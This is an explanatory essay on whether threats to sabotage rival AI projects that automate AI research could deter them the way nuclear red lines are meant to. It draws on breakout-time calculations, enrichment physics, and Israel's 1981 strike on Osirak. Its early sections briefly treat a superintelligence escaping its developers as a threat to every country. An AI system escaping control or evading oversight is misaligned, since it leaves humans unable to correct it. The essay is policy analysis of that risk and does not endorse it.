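# Nuclear breakout time and enrichment red lines as precedents for deterring AI recursion

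## The proposed red line on automated AI research and its nuclear models

Nuclear breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, counted from the decision to do so. Governments estimate it to know how long they would have to react. Some have attacked rather than wait. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Since early 2025, some strategists have wanted to draw a comparable line in artificial intelligence (AI), at the point where a developer hands AI research over entirely to AI systems. They call this step intelligence recursion, or recursion for short, and want states to threaten to sabotage any rival project that takes it. Can the threat of attack keep a rival from starting recursion, as governments hoped threats and strikes would keep other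 states from building a bomb?

### What recursion is, and why a rival would fear it

The proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper defines recursion as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from research that people run with the help of AI tools. In its illustration, a developer makes 10,000 copies of an AI system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. The copies work around the clock and together design the next generation of AI, which can then take over the research. Even if all this labour sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

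Ten thousand AI researchers working at 100 times human pace would do the work of a million people, so a tenfold speed-up in AI research is a fairly modest guess. It allows for work that extra researchers cannot speed up, such as a long experiment on a limited stock of chips. Hendrycks and colleagues do not calculate the tenfold figure from the million; they assume it to show how much even that speed-up would matter.

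Recursion gives other states reason for alarm even if the developer stays in control of what it builds. It might lead to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and then to new weapons faster than anyone else could field them. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries in most conflicts, for instance by crippling their infrastructure through cyberattack, while their nuclear deterrent stayed intact. A "strategic monopoly" would remove the deterrent as well. AI might find the submarines and mobile launchers that other states rely on to survive a first strike, or improve missile defence enough to stop their retaliation.

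If the developer loses control, the rival is no safer, because a superintelligence that escaped its makers would endanger every country. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, tie this danger to recursion in particular, because AI systems would have wide freedom to design their successors with very little human supervision. They think even the developer's allies would have reason to worry.

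The case for dominance is the more disputed of the two. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), points out that states can keep nuclear command systems disconnected from outside networks, and that an attempt to disable a whole arsenal would probably miss some of it, perhaps leaving dozens of warheads for retaliation. Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that there will be a sudden leap. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and unevenly across fields, with years of testing and manufacturing between a discovery and any military use of it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Nobody has run a recursion to the end, so the disagreement is about forecasts. But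 deterrence depends on what rival governments believe, and a government could act on the alarming forecast even if Mazarr's is right.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states in this position will act. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each state holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it expects rivals to sabotage the attempt. This is partly a forecast. They expect great powers with so much at stake to threaten one another's AI projects whatever anyone recommends, and they consider today's projects fairly easy to disrupt. They also advise states to make the standoff less dangerous by telling each other in advance which steps would bring which response, building data centres far from cities, and letting outsiders see some of what goes on inside them.

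The responses form an escalation ladder, running from mild to severe. Espionage is at the bottom. Above it come covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and at the top are hostilities that reach beyond AI altogether. Starting low gives the target a chance to back down. It also suits an attacker who does not know how much force the job will take, as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence.)

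For the forecast to come true, several things have to happen in a row. Delaney takes the case in which the United States leads and China does the threatening, and reduces it to three premises with a rough probability for each:

- China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
- Given that expectation, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
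- Given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplied together, these probabilities come to about 25%. They are one analyst's judgements, and small changes to them would change the product considerably, but they illustrate how a series of individually likely steps can be less likely than not to all occur. The estimate concerns how likely MAIM is, which is a separate question from whether it is desirable.

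### Two nuclear models

The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack on the other without being destroyed in return. Hendrycks and Schmidt drew the parallel for a general audience in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published the same week as the strategy. They write that the American nuclear monopoly lasted about four years before the Soviet Union caught up, that fear of retaliation then kept both sides from striking first, and that AI might settle into a similar balance. But the threat they describe is "preemptive sabotage" of a rival on the cusp of superintelligence, whereas MAD rests on retaliation after an attack.

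A little algebra makes the difference plain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), gives the value a state would have to place on winning before a nuclear first strike became worthwhile:

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can reply, $D$ is the damage suffered if it does not, and $I$ is the loss from acting, whether or not the strike succeeds. Take $D = 100$ and $I = 1$, in arbitrary units. With an even chance of success, the prize must be worth 102 to justify the strike. If the enemy hides its missiles well enough to reduce that chance to 1 in 100, the prize must be worth 10,000. As $\pi$ approaches zero, the required prize grows without limit. This is the logic of MAD, which depends entirely on the second strike,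 the retaliation that survives the first.

The paper finds no such protection in the AGI race. A state that reached AGI first and kept control of it would be too dominant for the loser to retaliate, and if the winner lost control, both would be ruined. If so, a threat to retaliate afterwards would deter very little, and the threat has to take effect before the rival finishes its project.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, calling the MAD parallel "pedagogical" and describing MAIM as pre-emption, "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". They use the distinction to answer critics who faulted MAIM for lacking the features that made MAD work. MAIM needs no secure second strike, because the sabotage is not a reply to an attack. The victim does not need to know who was responsible either, because the prospect of sabotage alone lowers the value of the project.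 Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify, whereas MAD has helped to prevent nuclear war for generations.

Mazarr objects to the change of model because he thinks Cold War peace rested on the inability of either side to launch a successful first strike, and MAIM would replace that with a constant threat of one. He would rather have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and make their own hard to attack. Both camps agree that MAIM works differently from MAD, but they disagree about whether a standing threat of early attack can be stable.

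The Cold War therefore offers little or no useful evidence on that point. Better evidence comes from cases in which a state judged from outside how close another was to a bomb, decided that too little time remained, and attacked the programme. The main cases are Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran from 2025. Iran has become a more important example since Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in September 2025. After the strikes of summer 2025, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026 in a second joint bombing campaign, Operation Epic Fury, which according to The New Republic killed Iran's supreme leader and much of its security leadership.

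These cases fit MAIM imperfectly. In each, the attacker had nuclear weapons (Israel has never confirmed its own, but few analysts doubt them) and the target had none. MAIM expects a state that is behind in AI to threaten one that is ahead, and the most likely pair, China and the United States, both have nuclear arsenals. MAD still matters, because anyone planning to bomb an American or Chinese data centre would have to consider the risk of nuclear escalation. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the probability of such a war low in absolute terms. They also find that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. Attacking to preserve a monopoly is closer to what Israel did than to what MAIM requires of China.

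### Terms from deterrence theory

Deterrence makes an action less attractive by attaching a penalty to it. A red line is the act or level of capability that is supposed to trigger the penalty. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan is an implicit American red line, though Washington keeps its exact response vague.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose recursion as the red line for AI, and they do not think it has to be drawn exactly. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without fixing the threshold, and no rival seems eager to test it. But Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a term as empty as "AGI" would deter nobody. The AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided on whether red lines for autonomous research would work. One of them said that the more concrete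 the line is, the less it has to do with the intelligence explosion that people are worried about. Enrichment limits have a milder version of this problem. A percentage of uranium-235 is easy to state and measure, but it is only a proxy for the bomb that other states fear.

Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, as when a state arms an ally so that an invasion would stall. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that would outweigh the gains from success, as when governments promise economic sanctions against an aggressor even if it wins its war. MAIM is mostly denial. The lower and middle rungs of its escalation ladder target the AI project itself, and only the top, where attacks spread to other targets, is punishment. MAIM therefore depends heavily on whether sabotage would stop a project, which MIRI doubts. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful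 even against a rival determined to continue, because a threat tied specifically to recursion would push that rival towards less risky methods.

Strategists also distinguish preventive from pre-emptive strikes. A preventive strike targets a threat that may arise later, such as the strike the American government considered in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme. A pre-emptive strike responds to an attack that the striker believes is imminent. The usual example is Israel's destruction of Egypt's air force in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai. Many international lawyers would allow pre-emptive strikes in some circumstances but reject preventive ones, so governments have an incentive to describe preventive strikes as pre-emptive.

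By these definitions the strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran were preventive, since none of the three had a nuclear bomb. Hendrycks and Khoja say "preemption" because they regard a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to a state's existence. The 2025 strategy uses the term "preventive sabotage", Mazarr speaks of preventive war, and Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, reads the proposal as describing windows for a disarming preventive strike. "Preventive" seems the better word for an attack at the start of a recursion, because Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections in which superintelligence would still be months or years away at that point.

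### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. A state has two practical ways to get it. The first is to enrich uranium, using centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs, from about 0.7% in natural uranium to about 90%. The second is to run a reactor, where some of the ordinary uranium in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, and then separate the plutonium chemically from the spent fuel. Israel's targets in Iraq and Syria were reactors. Iran's programme relied mainly on centrifuges, and breakout time in the strict sense is a calculation about enrichment. An attacker targeting a reactor has a different deadline, the day it starts up, because bombing it after that could scatter radioactive material.

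### Three questions for the comparison

In a post that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks gave a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research as an example of a red line, and added that a recursion "would likely take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage". Each part of that statement has a nuclear counterpart, and the comparison depends on those counterparts.

- Can anyone estimate a breakout time for recursion? MIRI already borrows the word "breakout" for the gap between acceptable uses of AI and a decisive advantage, and thinks the gap may be too short to react in.
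- Could a rival see recursion begin? MAIM depends on it, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes the case that reliable observation is harder than its proponents allow.
- What would an attack achieve? It might end a project or merely delay it, and it might also convince the target to try again out of sight.

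## How breakout time is calculated

Breakout time is the result of a division. On top goes the enrichment work a state still has to do to get enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. Underneath goes the work its centrifuges can do in a year:

$$\text{breakout time} = \frac{\text{work remaining}}{\text{enrichment capacity}}$$

Breakout time is the enrichment work a state has left to do, divided by its capacity to do that work. A state with 1,000 units of work left, and centrifuges that can do 2,000 units a year, has a breakout time of six months. Capacity depends on how many centrifuges the state has and how well they run. The work remaining depends on how much uranium the state already holds and how enriched that uranium is. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, lists the same inputs. Inspectors with access to the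 plants can count or measure most of them. An estimate for AI recursion would need its own measurable inputs.

### The unit of work

A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride, a gas, so that the slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 drift towards the wall. What goes in is the feed. Two streams come out: the product, which is richer in uranium-235, and the waste, which is poorer in it. The separative work unit (SWU) measures the effort of that split. Paul Dirac worked out the underlying theory in 1941 for Britain's wartime bomb project, as the physicist Jeremy Bernstein (2010), in *Another Dirac*, recounts, and it rests on what physicists call the value function:

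$$V(x) = (2x-1)\,\ln\!\left(\frac{x}{1-x}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the share of uranium-235, written as a fraction (0.9 for 90%), and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. $V$ is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. The work needed for a given amount of product is then

$$S = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F)$$

where $S$ is the separative work in SWU, $P$, $W$ and $F$ are the masses of product, waste and feed in kilograms, and $x_P$, $x_W$ and $x_F$ are their shares of uranium-235. No uranium disappears along the way, so the feed must equal product plus waste, both in total mass and in uranium-235. That fixes the amount of feed:

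$$\frac{F}{P} = \frac{x_P - x_W}{x_F - x_W}$$

Once the three concentrations are chosen, everything else follows.

Bernstein explains the odd shape of $V$ with a physical argument from a 1942 paper by Rudolf Peierls and Klaus Fuchs. A separating device acts on all the molecules in the gas, but it separates isotopes only when it acts on two molecules that differ. The share of such pairs is proportional to $x(1-x)$, which is about 0.007 in natural uranium and 0.24 in uranium at 60%. Most of the early effort therefore goes into pairs of uranium-238 molecules, where there is nothing to separate.

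### A worked example

Start with natural uranium, at 0.711%, and suppose that the plant leaves 0.3% in its waste. Each kilogram of 90% product then needs about 218.25 kg of feed and leaves 217.25 kg of waste. The formula gives

$$S = 1.758 + (217.25 \times 5.771) - (218.25 \times 4.869) \approx 193 \text{ SWU}$$

Now start with uranium already at 60%, and let the plant leave 20% in the waste. A kilogram of product needs only 1.75 kg of feed:

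$$S = 1.758 + (0.75 \times 0.832) - (1.75 \times 0.081) \approx 2.2 \text{ SWU}$$

The conventional amount for one bomb is 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. Producing it from natural uranium requires roughly 5,360 separative work units (SWU), or about 13 months of work at a plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year. Starting from uranium already enriched to 60% requires roughly 62 SWU, or about four and a half days at the same plant.

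Leaving the waste at 20% enrichment throws away a seventh of the uranium-235 in the feed, but a state in a hurry may accept that loss to save time. Bernstein compares the choice to squeezing oranges, where someone with plenty of oranges can squeeze each one less thoroughly and still fill the glass. If the same plant stripped its waste down to 0.3%, the work would double to about 126 SWU, which would still take only nine days.

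### Why the percentages mislead

Enriching uranium to 60% takes nearly all the work needed to reach the 90% used in a bomb, even though 60% is only two-thirds of 90%. The table applies the formula to amounts of uranium that each contain 25 kg of uranium-235, assuming that enrichment starts from natural uranium and leaves waste containing 0.3% uranium-235.

| Enrichment level | Uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235 | Work to make it | Share of the work to 90% |
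|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 3,516 kg | none | 0% |
| 5% (reactor fuel) | 500 kg | 3,600 SWU | 67% |
| 20% | 125 kg | 4,790 SWU | 89% |
| 60% | 41.7 kg | 5,225 SWU | 97% |
| 90% | 27.8 kg | 5,360 SWU | 100% |

The first column of masses explains why. Natural uranium has about 140 other atoms for every atom of uranium-235, and enrichment is the business of getting rid of them. At 5% there are 19 left, and at 20% there are four. By the time the uranium reaches 60% there are two for every three atoms of uranium-235, so there is little left to remove. (The last step in the table, about 135 SWU, is larger than the 62 SWU in the worked example because here the plant wastes almost no uranium-235.)

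A state that enriches uranium for ordinary power reactors has done two-thirds of the enrichment work for a bomb, provided it makes enough. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) estimates that enriching to 20% takes about 90% of the work, in line with the table. Because a stockpile represents work already done, two states with identical centrifuges can have breakout times a year apart if only one has stockpiled enriched uranium. This is why the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited its stockpile as well as its centrifuges to keep breakout time at about a year.

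### One bomb's worth, and how soon inspectors should notice

The figure of 25 kg comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses inspections, cameras, seals and accounts, together called safeguards, to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA calls this amount a significant quantity, which its 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The significant quantity is 8 kg for plutonium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for uranium enriched to less than 20%. These quantities allow for losses in manufacture.

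George Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that a significant quantity is not the minimum a bomb requires, though people often assume it is. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore adds that changing the number would be expensive because the IAEA plans its inspections around it, and halving the plutonium figure would require about twice as many inspections. The Arms Control Association notes that some established nuclear powers have built warheads with less material than the IAEA's figures, though a first-time builder would probably need at least the full amount. Breakout time is proportional to the quantity chosen, so if 20 kg were enough, every time in the worked example would shrink by a fifth.

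Most news reports about Iran, including one in Fortune (2025), use the rule of thumb that about 42 kg of uranium at 60% is theoretically enough for one bomb if enriched further. The figure is the 25 kg divided by 0.6, or 41.7 kg, and assumes that no uranium-235 is wasted. The hurried plant in the worked example wastes some, so it would need nearly 49 kg. Before the strikes of June 2025, the IAEA estimated Iran's stock of 60% uranium at 440.9 kg. That is enough for ten bombs by the rule of thumb, or nine by the faster, more wasteful method.

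The IAEA bases its goals for how quickly inspectors should detect missing material on the time a state would need to turn each kind of material into metal parts for a bomb. It assumes the worst case, in which the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. An older edition of the IAEA's glossary sets out these goals, which apply where the agency has not been able to rule out undeclared nuclear activity.

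| Material | Estimated time to turn it into bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as compounds | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20%, or thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These goals set how often inspectors should visit. They have since become less uniform, and the 2022 glossary treats detection time as something to plan state by state. *Timely Detection Under the State-level Concept* (James Larrimore, 2012) described this change when it was already under way. The top row is worrying even on the agency's own figures, because a state could finish the parts a week or more before the month is up.

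A government deciding whether to act needs to know how much breakout time would remain after the attempt was detected. In 2022, when Iran had just accumulated enough 60% enriched uranium for one bomb, a senior diplomat told Reuters, in a report carried by Business Recorder, that Iran would need three to four weeks to enrich the material further and that the IAEA would need two or three days to detect the attempt. That left outsiders several weeks to respond. In the worked example, breakout takes four and a half days, so the same detection delay would leave about two days to confirm the finding, decide what to do and do it.

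### What the number leaves out

The first omission from breakout time is the work of turning the uranium into a usable weapon. A state has to turn the gas into metal, shape the metal, combine it with the rest of the device, and fit the device to a missile or other means of delivery. The Congressional Research Service reports that US intelligence expected this work to take Iran about a year when the 2015 agreement was concluded. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, put it at "several months" in 2023. An Israeli assessment leaked in 2020 and cited by the Arms Control Association estimated that Iran would need six months to make the material and about two years to build a bomb.

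Historical comparisons are disputed. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Response to Bulletin Iran article* objects to an estimate based on China's first bomb, on the grounds that China had extensive Russian help and could work without interruption.

These times should be added together only if the work is done in sequence. The American estimate assumed that Iran could enrich uranium and prepare the weapon in parallel, so a year of each came to one year in total. On that assumption, cutting breakout time from a year to a week brings the first bomb hardly any closer, because building the weapon still takes a year. But it does allow a state to leave enrichment until last. Enrichment at an inspected plant is conspicuous, while the Arms Control Association points out that work on the weapon itself is easier to hide. Breakout time is perhaps best understood as the time outsiders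 have to act while the work is still at a known site that they can watch or bomb.

A state may also have secret enrichment plants. A breakout estimate assumes that the state uses its declared plants, with inspectors present. The US government judged that Iran was more likely to use secret plants, which analysts call "sneak-out", although neither Washington nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence that Iran was producing bomb material in secret. A one-year breakout time at declared plants does not measure how long a secret plant would take. A large stock of uranium enriched to 60% makes sneak-out more dangerous because a secret plant would need to do little further enrichment.

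Breakout time also depends on how often centrifuges break and how long operators need to adapt a plant from one enrichment level to another. Estimates of a centrifuge's normal output differ too. Bernstein thought Iran's early model might produce up to about 2.5 SWU a year. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* defends an average of one, based on eight years of Iranian operation. With 5,000 centrifuges starting from natural uranium, breakout would take five months at the higher rate and thirteen at the lower.

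Before the 2015 agreement, public estimates of its effect showed a similar gap. Alan Kuperman of the University of Texas wrote that the deal would leave Iran about three months from a bomb's worth of uranium, while President Obama had said twelve. The Belfer Center's *Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw* calls Kuperman's claim false.

Breakout time is counted from the decision to break out, so it does not indicate whether a state will make that decision. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put Iran's breakout time at "probably less than one week". That estimate is compatible with a public US intelligence assessment from the same year, which stated that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

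### Is it a good measure of danger?

In 2021 a State Department official defended breakout time to the Congressional Research Service as a useful way to quantify American goals in the negotiations. Negotiators can trade off the number of centrifuges, their quality and the size of the stockpile against one another, and breakout time gives them a common scale for judging whether giving way on one is worth a concession on another.

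In the Iran Times' *Breakout time doesn't mean anything*, the proliferation expert Jeffrey Lewis and Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group call breakout time and centrifuge counts a distraction from the inspections that would catch Iran if it cheated. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2014) made a tactical argument for putting transparency first, since Iran's negotiators seemed to have little room to move on centrifuge numbers but might have more on transparency.

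The Arms Control Association worries that a short breakout time can lead people to think a state must be stopped before it has enough uranium for one bomb. It can then be used to justify a strike, even though building the weapon would take much longer and the state may not intend to build one. A strike might persuade the state that it needs a bomb after all. A government would also gain little from a single untested weapon. Building several would require more uranium and more time, and would carry a greater risk of detection.

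Others dispute where the calculation should end. The IAEA classes all uranium enriched to 20% or above as "direct use" material, meaning that a state could make a nuclear explosive from it without further enrichment. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argued that policymakers were overlooking this about Iran's 60% stock. If that is right, a state with enough of this material has no breakout time left to measure, only the time it would need to build the weapon. Some scholars avoid using a single threshold. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) treats the capacity to build a bomb as a spectrum of technologies and skills, with uranium mining and a small research reactor near one end and large enrichment plants, expertise in explosives and suitable missiles near the other.

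Breakout time is a poor guide to overall danger, as its critics say, because it omits intention and secret plants. It is much better for comparing limits on known plants, but even that use depends on inspections, as Lewis and Vaez would expect. In September 2025 the Institute for Science and International Security left its breakout estimate out of its *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025), for the first time in over 15 years. After the June strikes, the Institute could only have guessed how many centrifuges still worked and how much enriched uranium Iran could reach.

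American officials kept giving estimates anyway. Axios' *What to know about Iran's uranium stockpiles* (2026) reports that, before the war of 2026, President Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff said Iran was a "week away" from bomb-making material. In February 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Iran was not enriching uranium at all. Witkoff's estimate makes sense only if Iran had centrifuges ready to run, because breakout time is the remaining enrichment work divided by enrichment capacity, which is zero without centrifuges.

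## Israel's strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981, before it had started operating. Iraq had no centrifuges, so Israel's deadline was the reactor's start-up rather than a breakout time. Eight F-16s wrecked the reactor in under two minutes. Advocates of preventive strikes have since cited the raid as the one that worked. Several scholars who have studied what Iraq did next think it was much less effective, and some think it backfired.

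### A research reactor with French supervision

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. Around the end of 1974, Iraq began negotiating with France for a reactor. The political scientist Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), writes that Iraq wanted a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France agreed instead to supply a 70-megawatt research reactor whose core sat in a pool of ordinary water. Reactors of this type have few neutrons to spare for making plutonium. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, still publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

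The fuel was a separate worry because the contract specified uranium enriched to 93%, which is weapon-grade. France later developed Caramel, a fuel enriched to about 7%, and tried to substitute it, but Iraq refused. In 1980 France shipped about 12 kg of the 93% fuel, which contained some 11 kg of uranium-235, less than half of the IAEA's significant quantity.

The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* lists the safeguards that Iraq accepted: regular IAEA inspections, French management of the reactor through 1989, automatic cameras around the core and seals on the fuel rods. France also promised to withhold fuel if it found evidence of misuse. Not all of these safeguards were in place by June 1981. The IAEA and Iraq had not yet agreed on a detailed inspection plan, and the cameras, according to Reiter, would probably have been installed before the reactor started.

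### Could it have made a bomb?

To get plutonium from Osirak, Iraq would have had to put extra uranium in or around the core. Reiter gathered several estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made if nobody stopped it. The last column of the table shows how long it would have taken, under each estimate, to make 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium.

| Estimate by | Plutonium per year | Time to reach 8 kg |
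|---|---|---|
| CIA | about 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists | about 2 kg | 4 years |
| France | about 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israel | about 8 kg | 1 year |

Jeremy Tamsett, who in Reiter's view wrote the best defence of the raid, assumed that Osirak would produce 25 kg of plutonium a year, enough for one bomb about every four months. The Congressional Research Service thought that producing enough for a single bomb would most likely take 10 to 30 years.

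The estimates vary partly with how openly they assume Iraq would have cheated. The CIA thought that a blanket of uranium around the core could raise plutonium output to 10 kg a year, but that Iraq would struggle to build one without the French or the IAEA noticing. Reiter emphasizes this difficulty. Producing enough plutonium for one bomb would have required some 1,200 separate movements of highly radioactive rods, each about a metre long, in and out of the pool. French technicians were on site continuously and filed daily reports. Iraq would also have had to falsify the operating records and explain to France why a research reactor was using so much fuel.

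American documents declassified decades later support him. They strongly suggest that the Europeans building the reactor had already secretly contained Iraq's nuclear ambitions, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021). Richard Betts writes in *The Osirak fallacy* (2006) that Iraq had made no move to build the reprocessing plant it would have needed to separate plutonium on a significant scale. Italy was supplying "hot cells", shielded rooms in which Iraq might have separated some plutonium, but foreign technicians regularly worked near those too.

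Israel had some grounds for distrusting the inspections, though. In September 1980, early in the Iran–Iraq war, Iranian aircraft bombed the same nuclear complex. They failed to destroy the reactor, but Iraq then kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months, saying the site was unsafe. Some French technicians stayed on, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel, but defenders of the Israeli raid still cited the gap as evidence that inspections were unreliable. The agreement also did not guarantee the French presence, probably the best of the safeguards, after 1989.

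### Start-up as the deadline

Israel tried several other ways to stop the reactor before bombing it. It asked France to cancel the sale, then leaked alarming stories about the reactor to the press. In April 1979 its agents set off explosions at the French warehouse where the reactor core was waiting for shipment. Assassins, presumably Israeli, killed three scientists working on the project. MAIM's escalation ladder follows much the same order, but at Osirak none of the steps short of bombing stopped the project.

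Prime Minister Menachem Begin argued for an airstrike before his security cabinet in October 1980. The deputy prime minister and the head of military intelligence were among those who doubted that Iraq could build a bomb or that a strike would succeed. Begin overrode them. He wanted to attack before the reactor began operating.

Israel later explained the timing to the United Nations by arguing that bombing the reactor once it was "hot" would have spread lethal fallout over Baghdad and hurt tens of thousands of people. The lawyer Tom Ruys (2018) notes in *Israel's Airstrike Against Iraq's Osiraq Nuclear Reactor* that experts were divided about that risk. Either way, the reactor's startup set the deadline, which had little to do with how close Iraq was to a bomb. Israel acknowledged that Iraq could not have had nuclear weapons before 1985, but attacked four years earlier because it believed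 it would soon be unable to attack at all.

Amos Yadlin, who flew on the raid and later ran Israeli military intelligence, describes the dilemma of when to attack in *The Begin Doctrine* (Institute for National Security Studies, 2018). While a reactor is under construction, an attack is feasible but has little legitimacy. By the time the danger is clear enough to justify an attack, the reactor is running and an attack is no longer feasible.

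Acting by the deadline also meant that Israel could not wait to see what else might change. François Mitterrand, who was keener than his predecessors on controlling nuclear exports, had become president of France the month before. In December 1981 his government decided that any more fuel for Iraq would have to be Caramel. Reiter found no solid evidence for some experts' suggestion that the raid prompted this decision.

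### The Begin doctrine and Resolution 487

The raid killed four people, including a French technician. Israel had planned not to claim responsibility, but Begin did, apparently because an election was coming. His government defended the attack with a general rule, now known as the Begin doctrine. As one delegate summarised it in the UN Security Council, Israel would not allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction against its people. Iraq had heard hints of "other actions" if diplomacy failed, but Begin did not state this red line until after the strike, so any deterrent effect of the doctrine could only come later, and mostly on other governments.

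Israel claimed self-defence, arguing that a state facing nuclear weapons need not wait for a first and possibly fatal blow. Ruys found that every government that spoke in the UN debates condemned the strike, although the American rebuke was mild. Some held that a state may defend itself only after an armed attack has occurred. Others accepted force against an imminent attack, under a test from the Caroline affair of 1837 that requires a necessity "leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation". A threat four years away does not meet that test, nor does a raid planned for months.

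On 19 June the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 487 (1981)*. The resolution strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and called on Israel to refrain from any such acts "or threats thereof". It also described the attack as a serious threat to the entire safeguards system, called on Israel to place its own nuclear facilities under safeguards, and considered Iraq entitled to redress.

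The Security Council imposed no penalty on Israel, and the law professor Anthony D'Amato saw some significance in that. In *Israel's Air Strike Upon the Iraqi Nuclear Reactor* (1983), he argued that governments often find it expedient to condemn a use of force in words but approve of it in practice by leaving the attacker unpunished. Ruys is not persuaded that the raid was lawful, because a weapons programme is not an imminent attack and general international law does not prohibit having nuclear weapons. He thinks proliferation is a matter for the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto the use of force.

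### A larger programme, out of sight

In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer draws on Iraqi sources that were unavailable to earlier writers and concludes that the attack "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist". In her account, Iraq's pursuit of a weapons capability before the raid was "both directionless and disorganized". She adds in a Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), that Iraq meant Osirak to give its scientists know-how in case the country later acquired a better reactor without inspectors, and never meant it to make plutonium for weapons.

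Reiter believes Iraq had more intent than that before 1981. He reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in defiance of the NPT. But the source for the order is a memoir by Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, and Reiter notes that several people who knew Hamza or his work accused him of exaggerating or worse.

The evidence is better for what happened after the raid. In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, who had been in prison since 1979, and set him to work on a bomb. According to Reiter, who cites Jafar's memoir among other sources, Saddam said that Iraq could not hold off Israel "without something to deter them with". Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. He took these figures from Jafar and from a television interview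 with Hamza, and he does not date them, so they are best treated as rough.

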